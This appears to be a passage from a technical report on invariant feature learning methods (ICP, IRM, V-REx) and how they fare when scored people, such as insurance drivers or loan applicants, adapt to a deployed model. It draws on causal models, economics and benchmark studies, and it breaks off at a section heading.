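# Invariant feature learning when people adapt to the model

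## What invariance methods promise and why a responding population tests it

Invariant feature learning is a family of statistical methods for building predictive models that keep working when the data change. An analyst collects several datasets on the same problem, such as from different regions or years, and looks for features whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them. The analyst hopes that a relation that held under several conditions will also hold under new ones. The two best-known methods are invariant causal prediction (ICP), which tests sets of features for this sameness, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which builds the requirement into the model's training.

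The founding papers drew many of their examples from gene experiments and animal photographs, where the subjects have no stake in the prediction. Banks, insurers, tax offices and fraud teams want the same robustness, but their data come from people who do have a stake and who may acquire a feature once they learn that the model rewards it. Below, the decision-maker is whoever trains and deploys the model, and an actor is a person or firm that the model scores and that can change its behaviour in response.

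### Ordinary training, environments and the worst case

Supervised learning starts from records that pair features $X$ with an outcome $Y$. For a car insurer, $X$ might hold the driver's age and the car's equipment, and $Y$ might be whether the driver filed a claim. A predictor $f$ turns features into a prediction, a loss function $\ell$ measures the error of each prediction, and the predictor's risk on a data distribution is its average loss over that distribution. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard procedure, picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pooled training records. In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) recalls the classical result that no procedure does better than ERM in the limit of large data if future records come from the same distribution as past ones and the analyst assumes nothing else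 about that distribution.

The data used to train a model and the data it is later applied to often come from different distributions. An environment is a setting with its own data distribution. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives two examples: ten countries whose records carry a country label, and economic data divided into consecutive blocks of time. In both, the analyst has data from a few environments and wants predictions for a much larger set, namely all the other countries or all future economic conditions.

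One way to say what "works everywhere" means is to judge a predictor by its worst environment:

$$R^{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f), \qquad R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is the set of environments the predictor might meet, and $R^e(f)$ is its risk in environment $e$. Arjovsky admits that the maximum is a coarse criterion. A single very noisy environment can dominate it, so two predictors with the same risk there look equally good even if one is worse elsewhere. An analyst who knew how likely each environment was could take a weighted average instead, but that knowledge is rarely available in a computable form.

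His first example shows how badly ERM can do by this measure. Three equations generate the data:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow \beta(e)\,Y + \varepsilon_2,$$

where each $\varepsilon$ is independent standard normal noise. The feature $X_1$ causes the outcome. The feature $X_2$ is an effect of it, and the strength of that effect, $\beta(e)$, differs between environments. The analyst has data from two of them, with $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$. Take equal amounts of data from each and work out the least-squares predictor: it is roughly $0.18\,X_1 + 0.054\,X_2$, with an average squared error of about 0.18. The predictor $f(X) = X_1$ has a squared error of 1, so on the training data ERM looks more than five times better. In an environment with $\beta = -200$ the ERM predictor's squared error is about 277, and the error of $f(X)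 = X_1$ is still 1.

Training for the worse of the two known environments, instead of their average, does not fix the predictor. Arjovsky proves that, under regularity conditions, this amounts to weighting the environments differently, and the best predictor for any mixture of $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$ still gives $X_2$ a positive weight. But the training data do show that the relation between $X_2$ and $Y$, though strong in both environments, changes between them. The best slope for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ alone is about 0.10 in the first environment and 0.05 in the second. Invariance methods use this kind of discrepancy.

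### Structural equations and the invariance condition

Equations like the three above form a structural causal model: for each variable there is one equation, which produces the variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term. The arrow marks an assignment, as in a line of computer code, and cannot be turned round. For the outcome the general form is

$$Y \leftarrow f_Y\big(X_{\text{pa}(Y)}, \varepsilon_Y\big),$$

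where $\text{pa}(Y)$ stands for the causal parents of $Y$, the variables that cause it directly. A feature on the other side of the outcome, like $X_2$, is anticausal. The traces that a fraud leaves in an account's history are anticausal features of the fraud. Machine learning researchers also speak of spurious features, which predict the outcome without causing it, through a relation that can change. $X_2$ is spurious in this sense, but a feature can be spurious without being an effect of anything relevant, if it merely shares a source with the outcome.

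Let $E$ be a variable that labels the environment and let $S$ be a set of features. The set is invariant if

$$Y \perp E \mid X_S,$$

which reads "$Y$ is independent of $E$ given $X_S$". In other words, once an analyst knows the values of the features in $S$, learning which environment a record came from adds nothing to the prediction of $Y$. In the example, $\{X_1\}$ passes and $\{X_2\}$ fails. The empty set passes too, because the overall distribution of $Y$ happens to be identical in every environment, although a predictor without features has a squared error of 2. So invariance alone does not make a set useful, and a problem can have several invariant sets.

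The causal parents form one of them under two conditions that Bühlmann states. The change of environment must not act on the outcome directly, and it must leave the mechanism $f_Y$ and its noise unchanged. It may change the features in any way. This follows because the distribution of $Y$ given its parents depends only on $f_Y$ and the distribution of $\varepsilon_Y$, and neither varies with $e$. For linear models, the causal coefficients also have the smallest worst-case squared error over all environments that meet the two conditions, however much those environments change the features.

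In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned this property into a method for finding causes. They warn that the condition may fail for a set that doesn't include all the direct causes, or that has an indirect cause in place of a direct one. They also exclude interventions on $Y$ itself, and for the most part they assume that no hidden variable influences both the features and the outcome. These are demanding assumptions in insurance. A driver who responds to a higher premium by driving less changes the chance of a claim, and if the insurer does not record mileage, no feature captures the reason for that change.

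### When the people being scored respond

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) describes an insurer that bases premiums on an estimate of the chance that a driver will file a claim. The insurer computes this estimate with a function $f$ of the car's colour and its number of safety features. Both correlate with claims, but only the safety features affect them. Drivers can use quotes from the insurer's website to find out which changes lower the premium, and then make those changes. Adding safety features lowers both the premium and the true chance of a claim, but changing the colour lowers only the premium.

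An invented example shows how each response changes the data. An insurer covers equal numbers of red-car and grey-car drivers. In a year, 10% of the red-car drivers and 6% of the grey-car drivers claim, because people who like speed also tend to like red. Half of the red-car drivers notice the discount for grey cars and buy grey next time, but drive as before. The grey group now claims at 7.3%, while the insurer still charges it for 6%. Suppose instead that the same two rates belong to cars without and with safety equipment, and that the equipment accounts for the whole gap. If half of the drivers without it install it, the claim rate for those drivers drops to 6%, the overall rate falls from 8% to 7%, and each group's premium still matches its claim rate.

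The change in safety equipment is a covariate shift: some feature values become more common and others rarer, while the outcome depends on the features as before. A predictor that uses the right causes may still make larger or smaller errors on average after such a shift, since some kinds of driver are harder to predict than others, but its estimate for each kind stays correct. The switch from red to grey changed the dependence itself. (The figures lean on the assumption that equipment explains the whole gap. If careful people also buy safer cars, part of the old difference came from carefulness, and a reckless driver who installs the equipment will not turn into a 6% risk.)

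Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, describe the two responses in causal terms. They treat a person's adaptation as an intervention in a causal model that contains the features, the prediction and the outcome. The adaptation is improvement if it changes the outcome for the better, and gaming if it changes the prediction but not the outcome. To tell them apart, an analyst has to answer a counterfactual question: what would this person's outcome have been if she had changed her features in this way, given the features she started with? Podimata's (2025) survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, gives examples from admissions. An applicant who studies more becomes a better candidate, but one who changes schools to get a higher class rank may not.

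An earlier definition, from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2015), describes gaming as behaviour that breaks no rule and involves no dishonesty, yet brings the individual an unintended advantage. This excludes a forged payslip, which the causal definition counts as gaming because it raises the score without improving the borrower's ability to repay. From here on, this report uses the causal definition, which suits fraud and enforcement better. Hardt and colleagues connect gaming with Goodhart's law, the maxim from financial policy that a statistical regularity tends to fail once people use it for control. They add that fear of gaming is a common reason for keeping scoring rules secret, especially in credit scoring.

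### A test environment that depends on the model

Suppose the insurer expands into a new region. Drivers there may be older and the roads worse, so the data follow some new distribution $P_{\text{new}}$. The insurer does not know $P_{\text{new}}$, but the distribution is what it is whichever predictor the insurer brings along. If the drivers respond to their premiums, that stops being true. Write $D(f)$ for the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying $f$. The two risks are then

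$$\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_{\text{new}}}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D(f)}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

$f$ appears twice in the expression on the right, once as the model being evaluated and once as a cause of the data used to evaluate it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a review of research on models that alter the data they predict, calls $D$ the distribution map and does not specify how the deployed model changes the data.

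Kühne and colleagues fill that gap with a game in which the decision-maker moves first, training on existing data and committing to $f$. The actor then inspects or queries $f$ and chooses an intervention $e$ on the features it can change, to maximise an objective $V_e(f)$, such as the saving from a lower premium minus the cost of getting it. The chosen intervention $e^*(f)$ determines the distribution on which the decision-maker's errors will count, so $D(f) = P_{e^*(f)}$. Before the decision-maker commits, a range of environments could arise, and which one will is not yet determined. The game makes the strong assumption that actors know the rule. Podimata defends this assumption as a worst case and says that real people seldom have full information about the rules applied to them.

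The usual way of comparing models doesn't work with this order of moves. An analyst normally scores two candidates, $f$ and $g$, on the same held-out records. Here $f$ needs records from $D(f)$ and $g$ needs records from $D(g)$, and neither set exists yet. Old records can also be misleading. While the insurer ignores colour, drivers can't lower their premiums by changing it, so colour keeps its old correlation with claims. An analyst looking at those records will find that the insurer has neglected a useful predictor, but the correlation weakens once the insurer starts to charge for colour.

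Invariance seems to offer a way around the difficulty. Let $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ be the set of all environments that actors could bring about. As Kühne and colleagues observe, whichever of these environments the actors choose in response to $f$, the risk there cannot exceed the worst-case risk $R^{\text{worst}}(f)$. A decision-maker who keeps $R^{\text{worst}}(f)$ low therefore needs to know only what actors can do, not what they want. This may be too cautious, because drivers want cheap cover and have no interest in making the insurer's errors as large as possible. Still, invariance methods promise decision-makers this kind of guarantee before deployment, using existing data.

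### An old problem in economics

Economists encountered the problem long before machine learning researchers did. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would influence the activity it predicted. The idea closest to invariance comes from the Norwegian econometrician Trygve Haavelmo. *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* (Haavelmo, 1944) starts from the puzzle that, in applied work, simple relations often fit the observed data better than theory predicts and then break down on new data.

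Haavelmo's example is a car on a flat, dry road. A driver who records the throttle position and the car's top speed will find a very accurate relation between them, good enough to drive by. It will fail as soon as some part of the engine changes, because it depends on many other relations holding. Haavelmo says such a relation has little autonomy, a term he credits to a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have a great deal of autonomy with respect to the car, because they describe how some parts work whatever happens in the others. He also makes the point with algebra. If we describe an economy by several equations and solve them so that each variable is a function of the outside influences, the solved equations describe the data just as well as the originals. If we then replace one original equation, the other originals still hold, but in general the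 whole solved system changes.

Haavelmo distinguishes a relation's autonomy from its persistence. A relation is more autonomous if it would hold under a wider range of hypothetical changes in structure. Persistence depends only on the changes that actually occurred, so a relation with little autonomy can persist for decades if nothing disturbs the equations it depends on. Calculations on the data alone cannot identify the autonomous relations. The analyst has to know something about the mechanisms, and Haavelmo calls finding such relations an art. Peters and colleagues list autonomy among the earlier terms for the invariance they use.

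In his terms, the relation between car colour and claims has little autonomy. It depends on how colour tastes correlate with driving habits, and on buyers choosing colours by taste. A discount for grey cars changes how buyers choose.

Robert Lucas's 1976 argument centred on that kind of change. He reasoned that an econometric model summarises the decision rules of people who do the best they can in their circumstances. Policy is one of those circumstances, so people revise their rules when policy changes, and in his words "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". The standard example is the Phillips curve, the historical relation between inflation and unemployment, which economists mistakenly treated as a set of options governments could choose from. According to Marcellino and Salmon's paper on the critique, Lucas's argument convinced some economists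 almost completely, while many others carry on as if it were irrelevant. A premium formula is a policy in this sense, since drivers plan around it.

Haavelmo allowed for structural change of any origin, and Lucas pointed to a source that the forecaster's client controls. An invariance test on past data can miss change from this source, because it compares only the environments the analyst has. It can show that a relation persisted across ten countries or twenty years. But if no earlier model in those places attached a reward to the feature, nobody there had a reason to break the relation, and its persistence is no evidence about what happens when people do have one. (Where an earlier model did use the feature, the records already contain some of the response, so the test is more informative.) Car colour could pass in all ten countries if the link between a taste for red and a taste for speed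 were equally strong in each. The central question for invariance methods in credit, insurance and enforcement is therefore which relations that held in every past environment will also hold in $D(f)$, where people have a reason to break them.

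## How invariance methods choose features from several environments

An invariance method takes records from several environments and returns a set of features or a finished predictor. The methods differ in what has to stay the same across environments. ICP compares the whole distribution of a model's errors, IRM compares the best way of predicting, and a third family compares the average error. On the two-feature problem below, ICP accepts nothing, IRM picks one feature, and the third family picks the other.

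### Testing every set of features

Peters and colleagues built ICP on the invariance of the causal parents. An analyst who does not know the parents can still check which sets behave as the parents would. For linear models the procedure is:

1. Take every possible set of features, including the empty one. For each set $S$, regress $Y$ on the features in $S$ using the pooled data, and test whether the residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted outcomes) have the same distribution in every environment.
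2. Discard the sets that the test rejects at a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
3. Return the features that all the remaining sets share:

$$\hat S = \bigcap_{S \text{ not rejected}} S.$$

Several sets usually pass, and the data cannot show which of them is the set of parents. Taking the intersection avoids having to choose, and it leads to the guarantee

$$P\big(\hat S \subseteq \text{pa}(Y)\big) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

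A valid test at the 5% level rejects the true parents at most 5% of the time. When it accepts them, they are one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection can contain only true parents. This therefore holds at least 95% of the time, however many other sets the analyst tests, because wrongly accepting one of them can only shrink the intersection. The method also gives confidence intervals for the causal coefficients by taking the union of the intervals from all the accepted sets.

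The guarantee covers false inclusions only. ICP may leave out any number of real causes, and an empty answer always satisfies the inequality. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the selected features predict well. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where they can predict badly. The outcome is the sum of $X_1$, $X_2$ and some noise, and $X_3$ and $X_4$ are each equal to the outcome plus noise of their own. All the noise terms have variance 1. In the analyst's two environments, only the average of $X_1$ differs. Every set that contains $X_1$ passes the test and every other set fails, so ICP returns $\{X_1\}$. ICP is right to include $X_1$, but it misses $X_2$, which is also a cause, because the average of $X_2$ is the same in both environments. If that average moves by $t$ in a new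 environment, a predictor that uses $X_1$ alone has a squared error of $2 + t^2$, which grows without limit as the shift gets larger.

According to Kostin and colleagues, ICP in practice often returns the empty set or only a small part of the parents, because the environments are too alike or because a hidden variable affects the outcome. An empty set can mean either that the accepted sets have no feature in common or that the test rejected every set, which suggests that one of the method's assumptions is false. When Kostin and colleagues tried to predict the activity of one gene from nine others, the test rejected every set.

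Another obstacle is the number of feature sets to test, which is about a million with 20 features and about a trillion with 40. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) raise this exponential growth as an objection in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, and add that ICP needs variables with a causal meaning. The pixels of a photograph have no such meaning, so a method for images has to construct its features as well as choose among them.

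### One predictor that is best in every environment

Their example has two features. In an environment with noise variance $s$,

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0, s), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0, s), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0, 1).$$

As in the example from Arjovsky's thesis, $X_1$ causes the outcome $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of it. Here the effect has the same strength in every environment, and only the amount of noise varies. Regressing $Y$ on both features gives a weight of $1/(s+1)$ on $X_1$ and $s/(s+1)$ on $X_2$. The table shows the weights in two environments.

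| Features in the regression | Weights at $s = 1$ | Weights at $s = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ alone | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

When $s$ is large, $X_1$ predicts $Y$ poorly, while $X_2$ still differs from $Y$ only by noise of variance 1, so the regression relies mainly on $X_2$. Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same weight in both environments.

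ICP cannot find this answer. The residuals of the regression on $X_1$ have variance $s$, so their distribution differs between the environments, and with enough data the test rejects $\{X_1\}$ along with everything else. Strictly speaking the rejection is right, because the environments change the noise in the outcome's own equation, which ICP's assumptions forbid. IRM tolerates such changes. It splits a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the raw features into new ones, and a final step $w$, which turns those into a prediction. The two-level objective is

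$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}},$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments. The sum is the ordinary training error and rewards accuracy. The constraint is the invariance requirement: suppose an analyst fixed $\Phi$ and retrained the final step on one environment alone. The result should be no better there than the shared $w$. For squared error this amounts to requiring the same average of $Y$ given $\Phi(X)$ in every environment, which is weaker than ICP's requirement of the same distribution. A representation that keeps $X_1$ and drops $X_2$ satisfies the constraint. One that keeps both does not, since the best weights differ.

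The objective is hard to optimise, because checking the constraint for one candidate $\Phi$ means solving a separate training problem in each environment. The obvious shortcut is to penalise the distance between $w$ and each environment's own best weights, but Arjovsky and colleagues show that this penalty behaves badly. If $\Phi$ shrinks $X_2$ almost to nothing, the best weight on it grows to compensate, so the penalty jumps at exactly the point where $X_2$ disappears. Their practical version, IRMv1, fixes the final step at the number 1 and lets $\Phi$ be the whole predictor:

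$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big).$$

The first term is the training error. In the second, $w$ multiplies every prediction, and the gradient at $w = 1$ measures how fast the error in environment $e$ would change if the analyst scaled all predictions up or down slightly. If rescaling cannot reduce the error in any environment, the penalty is zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight invariance gets relative to accuracy.

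In the two-feature example with equal amounts of data from $s = 1$ and $s = 4$, ERM puts weights of about 0.29 and 0.71 on $X_1$ and $X_2$, with squared errors of 0.59 and 0.84 in the two environments. The gradients are $+0.61$ and $-0.61$, so scaling the predictions down would reduce the error in the first environment, and scaling them up would reduce it in the second. ERM minimizes error on the pooled data, where the two gradients cancel. IRMv1 squares them before adding, which gives a penalty of 0.75 before multiplication by $\lambda$. The predictor $f(X) = X_1$ has squared errors of 1 and 4 and no penalty. But a small weight on $X_2$ adds so little penalty that the best weights are still about 0.98 and 0.10 at $\lambda = 1000$, and they approach 1 and 0 only as $\lambda$ grows without limit.

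### Equal errors and stable averages

Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) drops the final step $w$ and compares the errors themselves. In the form given by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, it minimises

$$\sum_{e} R^e(f) + \gamma \cdot \text{Var}\big(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\big),$$

where $m$ is the number of training environments and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. A predictor that does well in one region by using a local quirk, and badly elsewhere, has unequal errors and pays for them.

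This works if the outcome is equally noisy everywhere. In the two-feature example it isn't, so the causal predictor's errors are 1 and 4. The predictor $f(X) = X_2$ has an error of 1 in both environments, and no other linear predictor makes the two errors equal. So with a large $\gamma$, V-REx uses the effect, $X_2$, and drops the cause. This is harmless until an environment changes the way $X_2$ arises, after which the predictor's error can grow without limit. A credit model could have the same problem, because incomes are less predictable in some regions for reasons unrelated to the model.

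Stabilised regression, which Pfister and colleagues proposed in 2021, is closer to ICP. It fits a regression on each of many feature sets, scores each regression for accuracy and stability across environments, and averages the predictions of those that score well on both. Unlike ICP's intersection, this average can use stable effects of the outcome as well as its causes. The method targets a feature set called the stable blanket, which consists of the outcome's causes, those of its effects that a change of environment (or an actor responding to the model) cannot influence, and the other causes of those effects.

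### Failures of IRM when nobody adapts

Every method needs training environments that differ in ways that expose which features are unreliable. In the four-feature example above, all four features form an invariant set across the two past environments because only $X_1$ moved. IRM and V-REx therefore both return the ordinary regression on all four. If the averages of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ all move by $t$ in the new environment, the squared error of that regression is $1/3 + t^2/9$.

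Counting equations gives an estimate of how many environments IRM needs. For a linear predictor with $d$ weights, Arjovsky and colleagues show that invariance is equivalent to satisfying one equation per environment. With fewer environments than weights, the equations leave many solutions besides the intended one, and the accuracy term then picks whichever has the lowest training error. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) gives an exact condition for a linear model with some unstable features. IRM recovers the right predictor if the environments outnumber the unstable features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses unstable features can satisfy IRM's constraint and beat the right one on the training data. A lender with 60 unstable features and 50 regional datasets would have too few environments.

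Their result for non-linear models is more pessimistic. They construct a predictor that has almost no IRM penalty and agrees with the ideal predictor on nearly all the training data, but behaves like ERM in environments far enough from the training ones. This is possible because a flexible model can follow one rule on the training data and another elsewhere, and the penalty is computed only on the training data.

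Kamath, Tangella, Sutherland and Srebro (2021) found a separate fault in IRMv1. Predictors that violate full invariance can pass its test, even on very simple problems. Full invariance requires that, among all the records the model scores at 0.7, the average outcome is the same in every environment, and likewise for every other score. IRMv1 checks only a single average per environment, which shows whether rescaling all the predictions together would help.

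The IRMv1 penalty can be zero for a predictor that depends on a feature whose relation to the label changes between environments, as an example with two binary features shows. Let $Y$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, with both values of $Y$ equally common. In every environment, $X_1$ disagrees with $Y$ in 10% of records. $X_2$ disagrees with $Y$ in 20% of records in one training environment and 25% in the other. The invariant predictor uses $X_1$ alone and predicts $0.8\,X_1$. Another predictor gives $0.956\,X_1$ when the two features agree and $0.294\,X_1$ when they do not. This predictor depends on $X_2$, but its IRMv1 penalty is zero (up to rounding) whatever the disagreement rate of $X_2$, so extra environments of this kind would not reveal this dependence. The table gives the squared errors, including those in a new environment where $X_2$ disagrees with $Y$ in 90% of records.

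| Predictor | $X_2$ wrong 20% | $X_2$ wrong 25% | $X_2$ wrong 90% (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8\,X_1$ | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Passes IRMv1, uses $X_2$ | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| ERM | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

With a very large $\lambda$, IRMv1 selects the solution in the second row over the one in the first because it has no penalty and a lower training error. That solution does worse than ordinary training in the new environment. This failure depends on the numbers, because the spurious solution would not exist if $X_1$ disagreed with $Y$ in 25% of records.

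### Benchmarks on images

The first large comparison came in 2021, when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the IRM paper, released DomainBed, a common test bed for methods that train in some environments and predict in others. It tested 14 algorithms with the same procedure on seven image datasets, and no method systematically beat ERM. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains in earlier papers to inconsistent evaluation.

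Newer results have not strengthened the case for IRM. One DomainBed dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and a model trains on three styles and predicts on the fourth. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracies of 83.8% for ERM and 81.1% for IRM. Most of the gap comes from sketches, the style least like the others, where ERM scores 77.1% and IRM 71.1%. Several methods based on other ideas score higher than both. In *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust (2026) still writes that existing methods do not consistently improve on ERM under a uniform protocol, and attributes this partly to a mismatch between the structure the methods assume and what real problems require.

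The image benchmarks are poorly suited to comparing methods for coping with unfamiliar environments. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the domains within each benchmark are similar, and that CLIP, a large model trained on captioned images, already classifies their images well without further training. CLIP's training data may have included the benchmark images.

### Causal features on tables of personal data

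Images also make it hard to test the claim that causes generalise best, since nobody can say which pixels cause a label. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, instead used tables of personal data, where every column has a meaning. Their 16 classification tasks came from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and included predicting a person's income and whether a patient will return to hospital. Each dataset comes divided into environments.

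The researchers sorted each task's features by hand, using published research and, for some of the hospital data, a doctor's advice. They counted a feature as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and there is little case for the outcome affecting it. A wider group, "arguably causal", also included features that plausibly but not certainly affect the outcome, and features that both affect the outcome and are affected by it. Features that are clearly effects of the outcome counted as anticausal. In the diabetes task, where the environments are racial groups, the causal features are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis gives people a reason to change how they eat. High blood pressure and heart disease are anticausal.

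Nastl and Hardt then trained a range of models on each group of features, from boosted decision trees to neural networks, and selected those most accurate on validation data from the training environments. The main comparison involved about 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the training and new environments. Models with the arguably causal features also beat those with the strictly causal features in all 16 tasks.

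Models using only causal features were less accurate, and their accuracy was no steadier across environments. In 7 tasks, models using all the features lost significantly less accuracy between old and new environments than models using only the causal ones. Causal features had the smaller loss only in predicting hospital deaths, where the model had learned to give the more common answer every time. Because that model ignored its inputs, it did not rely on any relation between features and outcome that could change in a new environment.

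In all five tasks that had anticausal features (effects of the outcome), adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environments. This counts against the advice to avoid such features. Used alone, the anticausal features did about as well as a constant guess in the training environments, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new ones.

Nastl and Hardt ran IRM, V-REx and three related methods on the eight tasks with enough training environments, and none of these methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. ICP returned at least one cause in only one of the six tasks where they tried it. They also checked whether errors in how they had sorted the features could explain the results, by moving single features between groups and by testing 500 random feature sets per task. The results held except in one task, which was to predict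 whether a pupil answers a question correctly. Dropping the feature for the skill being tested improved that task's accuracy in new environments, even though the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

Nastl and Hardt conclude that the assumptions behind causal prediction seldom hold in data of this kind, and that its proponents now have to produce real datasets where the methods succeed. They do not claim to refute the theory, and their results are limited evidence against it for two reasons. First, the strictly causal sets were small, with 4 of 23 features for income and 5 of 7,491 for hospital deaths, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the resulting models did little more than give the majority answer. The theorem needs all the causal parents, and sets that small almost certainly lack some. Second, the theorem bounds the worst case over every possible change to the features, whereas each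 task tests only one particular change. A causal predictor could therefore lose all 16 comparisons and still have the better worst case. But a better worst case gives a bank no reason to expect better results in the next region it enters.

### Why the causal features lost

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the causal features in the study were often unstable. They re-examine Nastl and Hardt's measurements of concept shift, meaning a change in how the outcome depends on a feature. They look at income, public health coverage and voting, three tasks where models using only causal features had fallen furthest behind models using all features. Many features classed as causal shifted the most, including place of birth and race in the income task, while many classed as non-causal hardly shifted. If a causal mechanism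 is the same everywhere, a complete set of causes should show no such shift, so Machlanski and colleagues infer that some features were misclassified or that unmeasured variables were distorting the results. On this account, the all-feature models did better because they could use stable features that were not causes.

Nastl and Hardt add a small simulation in which the outcome depends on one causal feature and, through a coefficient that can change, on several non-causal ones. If the coefficient is the same in the test data, the model with all the features predicts better. If its sign flips, the causal model does. This reconciles the theory with the benchmarks but makes the theory less useful. Nastl and Hardt sorted features as a careful analyst would, from the literature, and if that procedure picks unstable features, the analyst needs another way to find the stable ones. The simulation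 also doesn't show how often coefficients flip in practice.

Reddy and colleagues develop the explanation based on hidden variables. Whether a household receives food stamps depends on its circumstances, but also on unrecorded state economic policies, which may also affect household income. When these policies differ between states, so does the relation between income and food stamps, even though the underlying mechanism is the same. Features that don't cause the outcome can then help, because they carry information about the hidden variable. It may even be best to fit a different relation in each environment, which is the opposite of what invariance methods do.

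Their experiments use eight tabular tasks, which overlap heavily with Nastl and Hardt's. XGBoost, a standard boosted-tree method, averages 77.0% accuracy in new environments, against 64.9% for IRM and 63.1% for V-REx. These figures are averages over five randomly chosen settings of each method, without tuning. IRM and V-REx have penalty strengths that need tuning, so the gap probably overstates their disadvantage. XGBoost reaches 69.9% with the strictly causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all the features. Adding the remaining features to the arguably causal ones therefore barely helps XGBoost, and it slightly lowers the accuracy of a plain neural network, from 73.8% to 73.3%. Most of the improvement comes from adding plausible causes that the strict group left out, which fits the complaint that the strict group was incomplete.

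The direct evidence for hidden variables is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimate how much information the environment carries about the outcome once the features are known, and get values of about 2 for most of the tasks. A yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information, so these estimates cannot be right as they stand. A non-zero value would also fit other explanations, such as a mechanism that really differs between states.

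The size of the shift also matters. Suppose that in the four-feature example $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ all shift by $t$ in the new environment, as before, and $X_4$ does not. Predicting from the two causes alone gives a squared error of 1 for any $t$, and adding the stable effect $X_4$ lowers it to 0.5. The regression on all four features has an error of $1/3 + t^2/9$, which is the lowest of the three until $t$ reaches about 1.2, slightly more than one standard deviation of the noise. At $t = 3$ it is 1.33. Differences between American states may often be smaller than the 1.2 threshold, and shifts from people deliberately responding to a scoring rule may often be larger. No benchmark described here tests the second guess, because in none of them did anyone respond to the model under test.

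Kostin and colleagues show that a few labelled records from the new environment can be enough to choose between candidates. To tell apart two candidates whose errors there differ by $\Delta$, an analyst needs on the order of $1/\Delta$ records, plus a minimum that grows with the number of features, and no procedure can reliably do so with many fewer. Large shifts therefore require fewer records. In their simulation of the four-feature problem, eight records were enough to choose the stable features when the shift was large and all four features when it was small. An insurer entering a new region could collect these records before choosing a model. If drivers respond to the premium formula, however, it could not, because the records would have to come from $D(f)$.

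## Which relations in the data an adapting actor can change

Before deployment, a bank has no records from $D(f)$, but it can use a causal graph to work out which relations a response could break. A causal graph is a drawing of a structural causal model, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the game that Kühne and colleagues define, the actor responds to a model by replacing the equations that determine one or more features. The new equations may use variables that the old ones did not, and all the other equations stay the same.

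ICP and IRM look for a stable distribution of the outcome given the features, $P(Y \mid X)$, such as the share of high earners who repay. The distribution of the features given the outcome, $P(X \mid Y)$, such as the share of frauds that leave a certain trace, can be stable when $P(Y \mid X)$ is not. The table shows what generally happens to each distribution, depending on where the actor's response enters the graph.

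| What the response changes | Outcome given features | Features given outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A true cause, accurately recorded, with no hidden cause behind it | Same | Changes |
| A report of a cause | Changes | Changes |
| A feature that shares a hidden cause with the outcome | Changes | Changes |
| The way the outcome arises from its causes | Changes | Changes |
| An effect of the outcome | Changes | Changes |
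| Only how common the outcome is, where the features are its effects | Changes | Same |

### True causes

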